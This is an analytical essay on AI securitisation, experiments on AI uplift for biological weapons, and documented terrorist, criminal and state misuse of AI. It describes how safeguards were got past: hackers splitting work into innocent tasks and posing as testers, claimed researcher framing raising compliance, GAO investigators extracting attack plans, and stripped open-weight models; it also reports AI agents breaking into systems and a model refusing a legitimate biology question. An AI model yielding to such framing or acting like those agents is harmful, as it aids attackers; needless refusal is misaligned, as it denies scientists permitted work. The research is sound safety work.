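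In March 2025, the policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* that predicting that security agencies will soon take over AI can make it happen. Prominent people declare a takeover inevitable, and others rewrite their proposals to suit it. Money and attention follow, until hardly anyone asks whether the takeover is a good idea. Leicht thinks several groups have reasons to encourage this. Leading AI companies could gain government ties that newcomers cannot match, and defence contractors could gain contracts. Safety advocates might find Republicans more willing to regulate a strategic weapon than a commercial product.

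Abiri thinks companies use security language to avoid government rules, while Leicht thinks they use it to get closer to the government. Both can be right, since an established company might well want fewer safety rules and more defence contracts.

Leicht objects that a takeover would shut out experts and voters through secrecy, could not be undone, and might make countries without access to the best AI desperate enough to fight. Leicht also warns that it might damage a successful commercial industry and turn competition between companies into a more reckless competition between armies. Leicht is right that such policies are easier to start than to stop, but calling the change irreversible goes too far. The United States largely gave up its encryption controls in 2000, though that took years.

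Leicht also listed reasons to think that no takeover was under way in early 2025. Several of them are now out of date.

| Leicht's observation in March 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Defence work with AI companies was small and exploratory | Overtaken: a June 2026 presidential memorandum told the Pentagon to bring in frontier models faster |
| The Pentagon was making no strong push to adapt its command structures to AI | Overtaken: it has a new AI steering committee and is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command |
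| Washington had little appetite for heavy intervention in AI companies | Overtaken: the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 |
| Beijing kept its distance from Chinese AI developers | Partly overtaken: it has proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies |
| Private companies and investors were driving frontier AI | Still true |

These events fit Leicht's theory, but they also fit the simpler view that the predictions were right. Suppose a speech calls AI a grave threat and new controls follow six months later. The speech may have persuaded officials, or they may have already decided on the controls and used the speech to explain them. Or a powerful new model may have alarmed the speaker and the officials separately. A count of the words in the speech would be the same in all three cases, so researchers would need internal drafts, minutes or interviews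 that show what officials knew and when they decided. Comparing countries that faced the same models but talked about them differently would also help.

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that talk of an arms race is weakening the standards engineers apply to military and other dangerous equipment. Those standards grew out of the Cold War arms race, when Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped develop formal risk analysis. Starr thought technologists should estimate the risks and let society decide which ones to accept. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life.

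Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI developers now make both the estimate and the decision. They call the change in language that comes with this "safety revisionism". In established engineering, a safety case has to show that a particular system meets an agreed limit on harm in a particular use. They argue that AI developers have borrowed terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" without the agreed limit, so a system can sound safe without meeting the old standard. An army that relied on such a system might make deadly mistakes, and its enemies could exploit the system's flaws. Lowering standards to beat China could therefore weaken the United States in that competition.

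The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 gives this argument some support. It openly accepts more danger for the sake of speed, stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Tkeshelashvili and colleagues). But the Pentagon made that decision, not a technology company, which fits less well with the claim that technologists have taken over such choices. Khlaaf and Myers West also treat people who warn of human extinction as allies of rapid military adoption, which is true of some, although many want AI development to slow down.

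Bringing back the old standards would not settle how much AI risk is acceptable. In the survey, 35% of respondents set their limit for the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1%, while 12% would accept 20% or more. A 1% chance by 2050 of a disaster that kills ten million people comes to about 4,000 expected deaths a year, or one for every two million people in the world. Starr's limit for nuclear power was some 200 times higher. Yet many people would refuse that 1% chance, because ten million deaths at once are far worse for a society than the same number spread over centuries. Starr recognised this difference and thought a democracy should weigh the danger to society as a whole as well as to each person.

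## Experiments on whether AI helps novices with biological weapons

The security professionals surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues disagreed about who would use AI to make biological weapons. As Transformer points out, no AI-assisted attack has happened that could settle the question, so researchers study safer substitutes. They have asked volunteers to plan imaginary attacks, answer hard questions about failed experiments, and do harmless laboratory work that resembles part of making a virus. AI made beginners much better at answering written questions, but it showed no clear benefit in the largest public trial in a real laboratory.

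### Plans on paper

Early sceptics thought attackers could learn nothing from a chatbot that they couldn't find with a search engine. Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND tested this in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024). They gave each of twelve three-person teams one of four fictional scenarios and asked it to plan a biological attack. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two teams had the internet and a chatbot, with a different chatbot for each. The teams had seven weeks, and each person could work up to 80 hours. Experts then scored the plans from 1 to 9 on whether the biology and the logistics would work.

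Teams with one of the two chatbots scored slightly worse than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored slightly better, but neither difference was statistically significant. All the plans had serious flaws. An extra team of people experienced with language models did relatively well, while two extra teams without that experience did poorly. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the make-up of a team mattered more than whether it had a chatbot.

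The RAND study is now mainly of historical interest. It tested models from 2023, which sometimes refused to help. Only four teams used each model, so the study could have detected only a very large effect. The experienced team's result is a single case, but it raised the question of whether beginners know how to get good answers out of a model, a question that also came up in later studies.

OpenAI ran a similar test in 2024 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. The biologists used a version of GPT-4 that would answer sensitive questions. Access to the model raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

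### Questions about failed experiments

Jasper Götting, a researcher at the American biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, told the publication Transformer that getting a synthesised answer to a typed question is starkly different from searching for the pieces and probably failing. In 2025 Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. Each question lists several statements, and the person or model must pick all the true ones and no others. With five statements, a random guess is right one time in 32.

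Three dozen expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, using the internet but not AI or help from colleagues. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, and the best model outscored 94% of the virologists on questions in their own fields. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported in 2026 that the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists.

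Measuring how much AI helps beginners requires testing people, because a model's own score does not show what a beginner could do with its help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the company Scale AI, compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet. Participants worked on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight. The exception was a virus-design task for which everyone received the key scientific paper, which probably removed much of the advantage of having a model find it.

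Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, a roughly 3.5-fold increase, though those with AI still got most questions wrong. The study's headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds rather than of accuracy rates.

| Who took the Virology Capabilities Test | Average score |
|---|---|
| Novices with the internet only | 5.1% |
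| Expert virologists without AI | 22.1% |
| Novices with AI | 27.7% |
| o3 alone (2025) | 43.8% |
| Later models alone (2026) | 55–61% |

Novices with AI beat the experts on this test and on two of the other three that had expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, so this does not show that a beginner with a chatbot is as useful as a virologist with one. Also, only ten novices took the written tests, each answering many questions, while the other 47 participants did the programming tasks.

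Novices often did worse with a model than the model did alone. Many second-guessed correct answers, and those who deferred to the models more tended to score higher. In a laboratory, however, a novice has to do the work by hand, and one who trusts every answer will also act on the wrong ones.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience for a randomised trial. Most participants were undergraduates, and half studied biology or a related science. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

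An independent statistician assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. They could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory over eight weeks. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy, and measuring genetic material. The middle three made up the core workflow. Participants received safety training and a list of goals, but no scientific instructions. They had to work alone and could try each task as often as they liked.

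The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety classifiers, separate programs that scan conversations and block dangerous ones, were off. The group was therefore in a similar position to someone who has bypassed a company's filters or downloaded a model that has none. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group they came from, and the researchers had registered their main measure in advance. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a seat on the advisory board that approved publication, but blind judging and advance registration leave little room to bias the main result.

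Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core workflow (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio (the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it) was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The interval is wide because only nine people finished. If two more people with AI had finished and two fewer without it, the ratio would have been about 2 instead of 0.79, meaning that AI doubled a beginner's chances. The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. With so few finishers, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices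 in molecular biology?* says the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect", and the data support little more than that.

The individual tasks give more information because more people completed them. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among people who attended nearly every session, but an analysis that excludes those who gave up is more likely to be misleading. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group got through 21 of them.

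Few people finished, so the team combined the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% chance of any benefit. The estimate for the whole core workflow was 1.32. A modest benefit is the best guess, but the interval includes no benefit, and the team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. Even a modest gain can matter over a long plan, as the earlier arithmetic on chains of steps showed.

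### Hands and advice

The two 2026 studies are compatible because they tested different things: how well novices answered questions, and how well they did hands-on work. The usual explanation for the gap between the results is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people acquire through practice and can't easily write down.

Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* compares laboratory biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching someone else and then failing repeatedly under supervision. Even moving a small amount of liquid accurately can take a student more than 50 attempts. In Hear This Idea's interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, the weapons scholar argues that analysts used to thinking about nuclear weapons look for scarce materials, find that biological equipment is sold openly, and wrongly conclude that biological weapons are easy to make.

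Richard Moulange discussed "the end of the 'tacit knowledge' barrier" on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation concerned with global risks. He also points to AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria and work better than natural ones. Trained scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute produced those viruses, so the result is better evidence of how AI helps experts than of how it helps novices.

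The Active Site trial partly supports Olvera. So few people could measure liquids accurately at first that the researchers relaxed the requirement on the second day. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, as one would expect if people learn manual skills by watching. But both groups did much better than expected at growing cells, which also depends on sterile technique and a practised eye, and AI seemed to help most with that task. AI users struggled with DNA assembly, even though much of it is planning on a computer, which should have been a strength of the models.

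In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) investigated this for SecureBio and RAND by reading the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks. In the DNA task, participants had to choose the right pieces from a set and a suitable way to join them before starting the manual work. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials. The original study counted 56 of those as having chosen correctly, but only 12 finished the task, which made poor manual skill look like the main problem.

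According to the notebooks, many people had asked for several pieces, both right and wrong, and then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, only 29 of the 60 had a plan that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 succeeded, a rate of 41%, compared with the 21% that the original count implied. The models had often given bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

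If a better model had given all 60 people a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who found a workable plan may also have been better at laboratory work. Practical skill remained a serious obstacle, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed. But bad advice was also an obstacle, and better models can remove it.

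*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson et al., 2025), which reports a smaller trial, describes trying out a chatbot that could watch and listen as beginners worked. It kept telling them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. An experienced technician would have ignored the instruction, but a beginner could easily waste time looking for the button.

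### Newer models and more skilled users

The models in the Active Site trial are now more than a year old. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. The newer models also handle badly written questions much better, which matters because the beginners in the trial had trouble asking good ones. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture of their work. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than people who used them less.

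The upper limit of about 2.6 on the estimated benefit therefore may not hold for today's models. Improved advice makes a larger effect likely, but its size is unknown because nobody can calculate from a written test how many beginners will manage a delicate procedure. Forecasters who tried something similar before the trial greatly overestimated the results.

Laboratory trials will probably always lag behind the models. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, says this trial required a team of four for more than a year, ethics approval, and pilot versions of new tasks. It argues that the main constraint was a shortage of people able to run such a study, more than a shortage of money. Later trials should be quicker now that the methods exist, but a company that releases several models a year can't wait for a trial before each release.

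The Active Site trial has other limits that would apply with any model. Participants had a working laboratory and a stock of materials, and did not have to combine the tasks into one project. Olvera adds that the virus was simpler than influenza and that nobody had to spread anything. A person working alone in a secret workshop would have a harder task. But a real attacker could also work full time for years, study at home and recruit a friend with a biology degree.

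Most of this research tests complete beginners, who have the furthest to go. A group with some scientific training, as Aum Shinrikyo had, might gain more from good advice. There is some evidence of this, though not from laboratory work. In 2026 Anthropic tested 33 PhD-level biologists on planning tasks related to catastrophic attacks, and reported average scores of 0.64 with its Claude Mythos Preview model and 0.37 with the internet alone. None of the plans was fully workable. A laboratory trial with people who have a year or two of training would be more informative about terrorist groups than another trial with beginners.

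### Policies that rest on the evidence

The link between these experiments and policy is clearest at the AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their biological safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background make weapons. Hindustan Times reports that results like those of the Virology Capabilities Test influenced such decisions. Zhang and colleagues mention that Anthropic's trials, in which Claude models helped novices plan how to acquire a weapon, contributed to the company's decision to apply a stricter safety level to Claude Opus 4.

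"Could not rule out" is a low standard of proof, but the Active Site trial does not remove the reason for using it, because the trial did not rule out a 2.5-fold benefit. Even a small benefit could justify some caution. As an illustration with invented figures, if without AI there would be one attack per century that killed a million people, and AI raised the rate to 1.4, it would add 4,000 expected deaths a year. A filter that prevented half of that increase would save 2,000 lives a year.

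Company safeguards are the policy whose justification weakens most if uplift is small, since their only purpose is to deny people help. They can also obstruct biologists' legitimate work. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), a post on a researcher's blog, describes asking several models about a published method for preparing patients' samples for genetic analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The open-weight models answered, and an expert gave two of their answers 85%, compared with 75% for the older Claude Opus 5. One question marked by one judge is a weak test of quality, but it is a fair example of a filter that stopped an honest scientist and would not have stopped anyone willing to use a different model.

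It is also uncertain how well the filters stop dishonest users. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards, and concluded that safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. That conclusion is too strong, because someone whose question looks harmless never triggers a safeguard, which is different from getting past one. The study also suggests that a plausible wrong answer may deter a determined attacker better than a refusal, since a refused attacker knows to look elsewhere. The Active Site transcripts show how well wrong answers can derail a project. Deliberately giving wrong answers would be reckless, though, because the same filter that refused the blog's author would instead have quietly misled a hospital researcher.

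If AI turned out to give novices little additional help with biological weapons, it would be sensible to keep narrow filters on the most dangerous requests and give identified biologists fuller access, rather than refuse basic questions about DNA.

Screening of DNA orders depends much less on the experiments. A supplier compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. American guidance on this dates from 2010, long before chatbots became a concern. According to a *Science* report listed by Homeland Security Newswire, the United States has now imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA to deter bioterrorism, and biosecurity experts have given the rules "tempered praise".

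Screening would be worth having even if AI gave beginners no help, because it also stops trained biologists working without AI. It does nothing about pathogens obtained in other ways, and it works only if suppliers check orders properly, which most suppliers in the MIT study did not. AI can also weaken screening. In 2025, Microsoft researchers and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI design tools could alter harmful proteins enough for screening software to miss some of them. The software's makers then improved it. Trials with novices don't measure this problem, which comes from skilled people using specialised tools.

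Britain set up its AI Biosecurity Lab, the first of its kind, in 2026. The lab aims to use AI to speed up research on diseases, medicines and vaccines, and to make sure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, it has £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google DeepMind will cooperate on research and look to provide access to its models.

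The British lab's medical work would make sense however much uplift AI provides. Its security work would too, provided that the lab measures the danger instead of assuming it. Large trials with current models and partly trained people are missing, and if METR is right that skilled staff are the bottleneck, a permanent institution could help by keeping a team together between studies. The funding calls for care because the companies could provide two-thirds of it, and they have a commercial interest in whether the lab finds their models dangerous. A reasonable condition for accepting their money would be that the lab registers its trials in advance and publishes the results whatever they show, as Active Site did.

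## Evidence from misuse and from tests of released models

Laboratory trials test one kind of help on one kind of attacker. Police files, AI companies' reports and interviews with former fighters cover many more people, most of whom wanted AI for something simpler than growing a virus. But these sources lack a comparison group, so nobody can tell how the same people would have managed without AI.

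Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), a press release from a London non-profit, mentions more than 30 public cases in which AI gave practical help with terrorism, extremist violence or mass violence. The cases involve at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths. The death toll does not measure AI's contribution, because some of the attackers would probably have killed people without it.

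### Lone attackers and terrorist groups

On January 1, 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, an American soldier, shot himself outside a Las Vegas hotel in a Tesla Cybertruck loaded with fireworks and fuel. The truck exploded and injured seven people. Police found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and ammunition. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him publicly available information along with warnings. Livelsberger served in the Special Forces, so he may not have needed much help. Experts interviewed by DW say that would-be terrorists in general can find bomb-making instructions online fairly easily without AI.

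Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, thinks this objection misunderstands how chatbots help. In *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), he writes that someone becoming radicalised alone may get many small pieces of advice and encouragement over a long conversation, none of them decisive. This is plausible, but a list of cases cannot confirm it. Researchers would need the full conversations, including those of people who asked similar questions and then hurt nobody.

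The best evidence of misuse by an organised group comes from Nigeria. *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) describes interviews with 27 former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram. They said the group had used leading AI systems since 2023 to operate captured weapons, make bombs deadlier, study failed attacks and improve its secrecy. AI also helped fighters learn to arm drones.

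Ingram's *The Handler Was the App* retells an episode from the study behind the article. Boko Haram fighters wanted to jump motorcycles over the trenches that protected a base, and an AI system gave them steps to follow. Mechanics adjusted the engines for faster acceleration, and the riders trained over ditches lined with glass and set alight until they could clear them reliably. The group then captured the base. The fighters got advice from the AI but still had to practise to gain the skill, much as the laboratory trials would lead one to expect. But a lone attacker would not have Boko Haram's mechanics, motorcycles and men willing to train this way.

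Former members may misremember what AI did, or give it too much credit. Juelich spoke to them 57 times, so she could compare their accounts, but nobody can test how the assault would have gone without the chatbot. She also reports that the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code instead of a human engineer to write guidance software for a rocket.

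Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) make a good general case for scepticism in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* They point out that terrorists have usually preferred cheap, reliable tools that are easy to adapt, and that many feared uses of AI remain hypothetical. The interviews support the first point, since a chatbot on a phone is that kind of tool, but they make the second less reassuring. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, CSIS expects the effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", which fits the Nigerian evidence.

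There is much less evidence about biological and chemical weapons. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), computer scientist Stephen Casper said that people connected with the Red Fort attack in India had consulted AI models about making poisons such as ricin. He added that there has been no major biological or chemical incident involving AI so far. Asking about ricin shows interest, but it does not show that the answer was correct or that the person could have used it.

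### Criminals and states

Most documented misuse by criminals and states concerns computers. A Guardian report summarised in Liberal.gr's *Το ChatGPT πρόσφερε συνταγές για βόμβες και συμβουλές για hacking* gives three examples that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. Criminals used Anthropic's model Claude in a large extortion campaign, in which it wrote code, helped choose which stolen data to use and composed the demands. Others charged up to $1,200 for ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. North Koreans used Claude in fraudulent applications for jobs at foreign technology companies.

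In November 2025 Anthropic described a more ambitious operation, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers broke their work into innocent-looking tasks and told Claude that it was testing a company's defences. They then directed it at about 30 organisations and got into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people made only a few decisions per target. Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the hackers still had to check its results.

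China already has capable hackers, so Claude probably gave them mainly speed and labour, whereas a criminal with little training might gain a skill he never had. Making models refuse to explain basic hacking therefore does little to stop a state, but an AI company can notice when one customer runs thousands of suspicious tasks.

Nearly all of these details come from Anthropic, reporting on its own product. Only Anthropic can read the relevant conversations, so there is no better source, but outsiders can't easily check what it left out. Reporting that it caught spies makes a company look vigilant and its model look powerful, while reporting that it failed to act is less flattering. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes a shooting that the attacker allegedly planned with ChatGPT. OpenAI had not contacted local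 police, although its safety team had recommended doing so.

Published cases are weak evidence of which company's models criminals use most. Claude appears in them often partly because Anthropic publishes the misuse it finds. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer will not appear in any company's report.

### Asking models to help with an attack

Testers can avoid some of these gaps by posing as attackers. Tech Against Terrorism did this in its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, published in July 2026. It listed about 150 ways to misuse AI for terrorism and tested 26 of them on 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Each request came in three versions, in which the user wanted to cause harm, gave no purpose, or claimed to be a researcher. The testers made each request once, without a jailbreak or a follow-up. The Media Line's *Saudi Arabia Warns AI Is Becoming a Counterterrorism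 Threat* gives the total as 2,339 graded answers, or about 87 per model.

An AI agent ran the web searches that a competent person might run in a similar time. Graders compared the model's answer with the results and counted it as uplift if it took the user further than the searches did. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, they also considered accuracy, because a confident but wrong answer doesn't help the user.

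Almost a third of the responses gave meaningful uplift. The models refused outright 57% of the time, and in another 15% of cases they began by refusing but then answered. If outright refusals gave no uplift, about three-quarters of the remaining responses did. Hadley reports that 15 of the 27 models went beyond public information at least once on explosives or on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that nine gave accurate instructions someone could act on.

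Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons or obtaining guns. They complied with 42% of requests when the user claimed to be a researcher, compared with 17% when the user claimed to want to cause harm, although the technical content was the same.

The two models whose safeguards had already been removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests, but they do not account for the overall result. Even if all their answers counted as uplift, the other 25 models would still have an uplift rate of roughly 28%, assuming each model answered equally often.

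The same organisation chose the questions, defined uplift and graded the answers. It says that it paid for the work itself, took no money from the companies whose models it tested and had no conflict of interest. But it works on terrorism and offers to help developers test their models, so it has some interest in finding a problem. Removing the dangerous details from the published version was sensible, but it prevents most readers from checking the grades. A second team could grade the unredacted answers without knowing which model wrote them.

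Some results depend less than others on the graders' judgement. Outright refusals are easy to recognise, and the effect of claiming to be a researcher comes from comparing otherwise identical requests. The figure of almost a third is less certain, because careful graders could disagree about how much an answer adds to what a web search would find. It is also an average over models, several of them small and little used, so it does not describe what a typical user of a popular chatbot would get.

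Hadley calls the figures a lower bound because a real attacker would argue with a refusal or try again. That is fair for what models will write, but the benchmark does not necessarily underestimate attacks, since volunteers with good written advice often failed in the laboratory.

In spring 2026, investigators at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, secretly tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. They asked two of the models for help planning a bombing and the other two for help planning an attack on the electrical grid. All four refused at first. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, the investigators got around the safeguards and had a plan from each model in under 12 hours. Experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect.

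MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* adds that the investigators used outside sources and their own experience to put the plans together. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* mentions inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers and an attack date when the intended event was not taking place. Anthropic asked whether AI had offered any advantage over an ordinary web search. The GAO agreed that this comparison would be useful but had not made it.

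Four successes in four attempts are consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a method that works only about 40% of the time. But one success is enough to show that a platform's safeguards can fail, which was the main thing the GAO wanted to learn. OpenAI later took the requests that had produced 325 of the answers and gave them to its newer GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often. This is encouraging but incomplete evidence, because a person who is refused can change the question. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* argues that how much the result matters depends on the other defences behind the chatbot. An attacker with a plan must still obtain materials without attracting attention.

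A study of ten chatbots by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found Claude relatively hard to misuse. According to ASIS International, eight of the chatbots helped would-be attackers in more than half of their responses, and only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more often than not. Claude was also among the safest models in the Tech Against Terrorism pilot. Agreement between separate teams is better evidence than either ranking alone, though the GAO got past Claude's safeguards too.

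Tech Against Terrorism has since tested more than 130 models, and three in five failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. If 300 of the questions concerned such subjects and a model had a one-in-200 chance of fully answering each, it would fail about 78% of the time. This strict standard is reasonable if one answer could contribute to a massacre, but many of the models that failed may refuse nearly all such questions.

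Open-weight and closed models scored about equally well in the form their developers released, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can cheaply remove its safeguards and share the result. One of Meta's older models scored 97 with its safeguards and about 3 after someone removed them. Tech Against Terrorism counted more than 29,000 repositories on Hugging Face that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards.

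The organisation found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models, apart from one extremist chatbot. It presumably meant the stripped versions, since its own list includes many attackers who used ordinary ones. The former Boko Haram members also described using mainstream systems. Hadley argues that a stripped model would be ideal for terrorists because no company can see or stop its use. With so little evidence of such use so far, this is a forecast, and the same lack of visibility would make it hard to tell when it had come true.

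### Mythos and the strength of the cyber evidence

Researchers know much more about cyberattacks than about epidemics because they can check the results. They can confirm whether a program has a flaw and whether a test network keeps an intruder out, but they cannot safely run an equivalent test with an epidemic.

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview. The model could, without human guidance, find zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) and write code to exploit them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws*. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's multi-step simulated attacks.

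Anthropic did not release Mythos to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos, over ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had helped it find in Firefox 148. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious, and judged that Mythos raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

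Anthropic also used Mythos to examine more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

| Flaws in open-source software that Mythos rated serious | Number by May 22, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Found by Mythos | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Checked and real | 1,587 |
| Checked, real and serious | 1,094 |

These results are more convincing than most companies' claims about their own products. Outside security firms did most of the checking, and Mozilla had no reason to invent faults in its own browser. But 38% of the checked flaws were either less serious than Mythos had rated them or not real. If the partners' count contained as many errors, their 10,000 would fall to about 6,000, which is still very large for a few weeks' work.

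The ability to find software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. An attacker who finds a flaw writes code to exploit it, while the program's maker writes a patch, a small correction that users install. The maker has the advantage of owning the code, and one patch can protect millions of people, but an attacker needs only one flaw that still works.

Partial repairs help less than one might expect. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and an attacker finds five of them at random. The attacker has a 77% chance of finding at least one unfixed flaw if the maker has already fixed 75, and a 23% chance if the maker has fixed 95.

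By late May, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and others who maintain open-source software, and they had fixed 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Many of the reports were recent, so the number fixed was bound to rise, but finding flaws had become much faster than fixing them.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on June 2 that about 150 more organisations would join the project, which combines restricted access with stronger defences. Hendrycks and colleagues tend to emphasise the first approach, and supporters of resilience the second. Keeping Mythos private gave defenders a head start, but this does little to protect organisations, such as hospitals, that do not install the patches. The head start is also temporary, because other developers will build similar models.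 Hadley cites British and American government tests in July which found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, did not stop it from trying to write code to exploit flaws.

AI agents have also broken into real systems without a criminal directing them. According to the Harvard Gazette, in 2026 agents built by four American companies, including Google and Anthropic, got into hundreds of computer systems belonging to businesses and public bodies in the United States and Australia. These break-ins are strong evidence that agents' hacking ability extends beyond simulations.

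### Predicting the first major attack

Juelich writes that the known cases of terrorists using AI have not yet included a catastrophic mass-casualty attack. A few years without one are weak evidence that the danger is small. If attacks happen at random at a steady rate, and none happens in *T* years, the rate could still be as high as about 3/*T* a year, by the usual 95% standard. Four years without an attack since ChatGPT's release would be consistent with a rate of up to three every four years. For models as capable as Mythos, which have existed for only about eight months, the limit is more than four a year. These are upper limits, and the true rates may be far lower.

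The record of past warnings is also a reason not to assume the worst. Homeland Security Newswire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future* notes that the Bush administration feared terrorists with weapons of mass destruction after September 11, yet over the next two decades terrorists produced only crude ones. Twenty years without a more sophisticated attack are much more informative than eight months, and imply a rate below about one such attack every seven years. But that rate comes from a period when would-be attackers had no AI to advise them.

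Specific predictions are a better test of who understands the danger. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock et al., 2026), written for Harvard's Belfer Center, considers how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to such an attack. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about a first major cyber, biological or chemical attack. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that "major" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. He also made several forecasts in the interview, some easier to disprove than others.

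| Casper's forecast | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| The attack will probably involve an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one | The attackers use a closed model that testers had previously rated as well protected |
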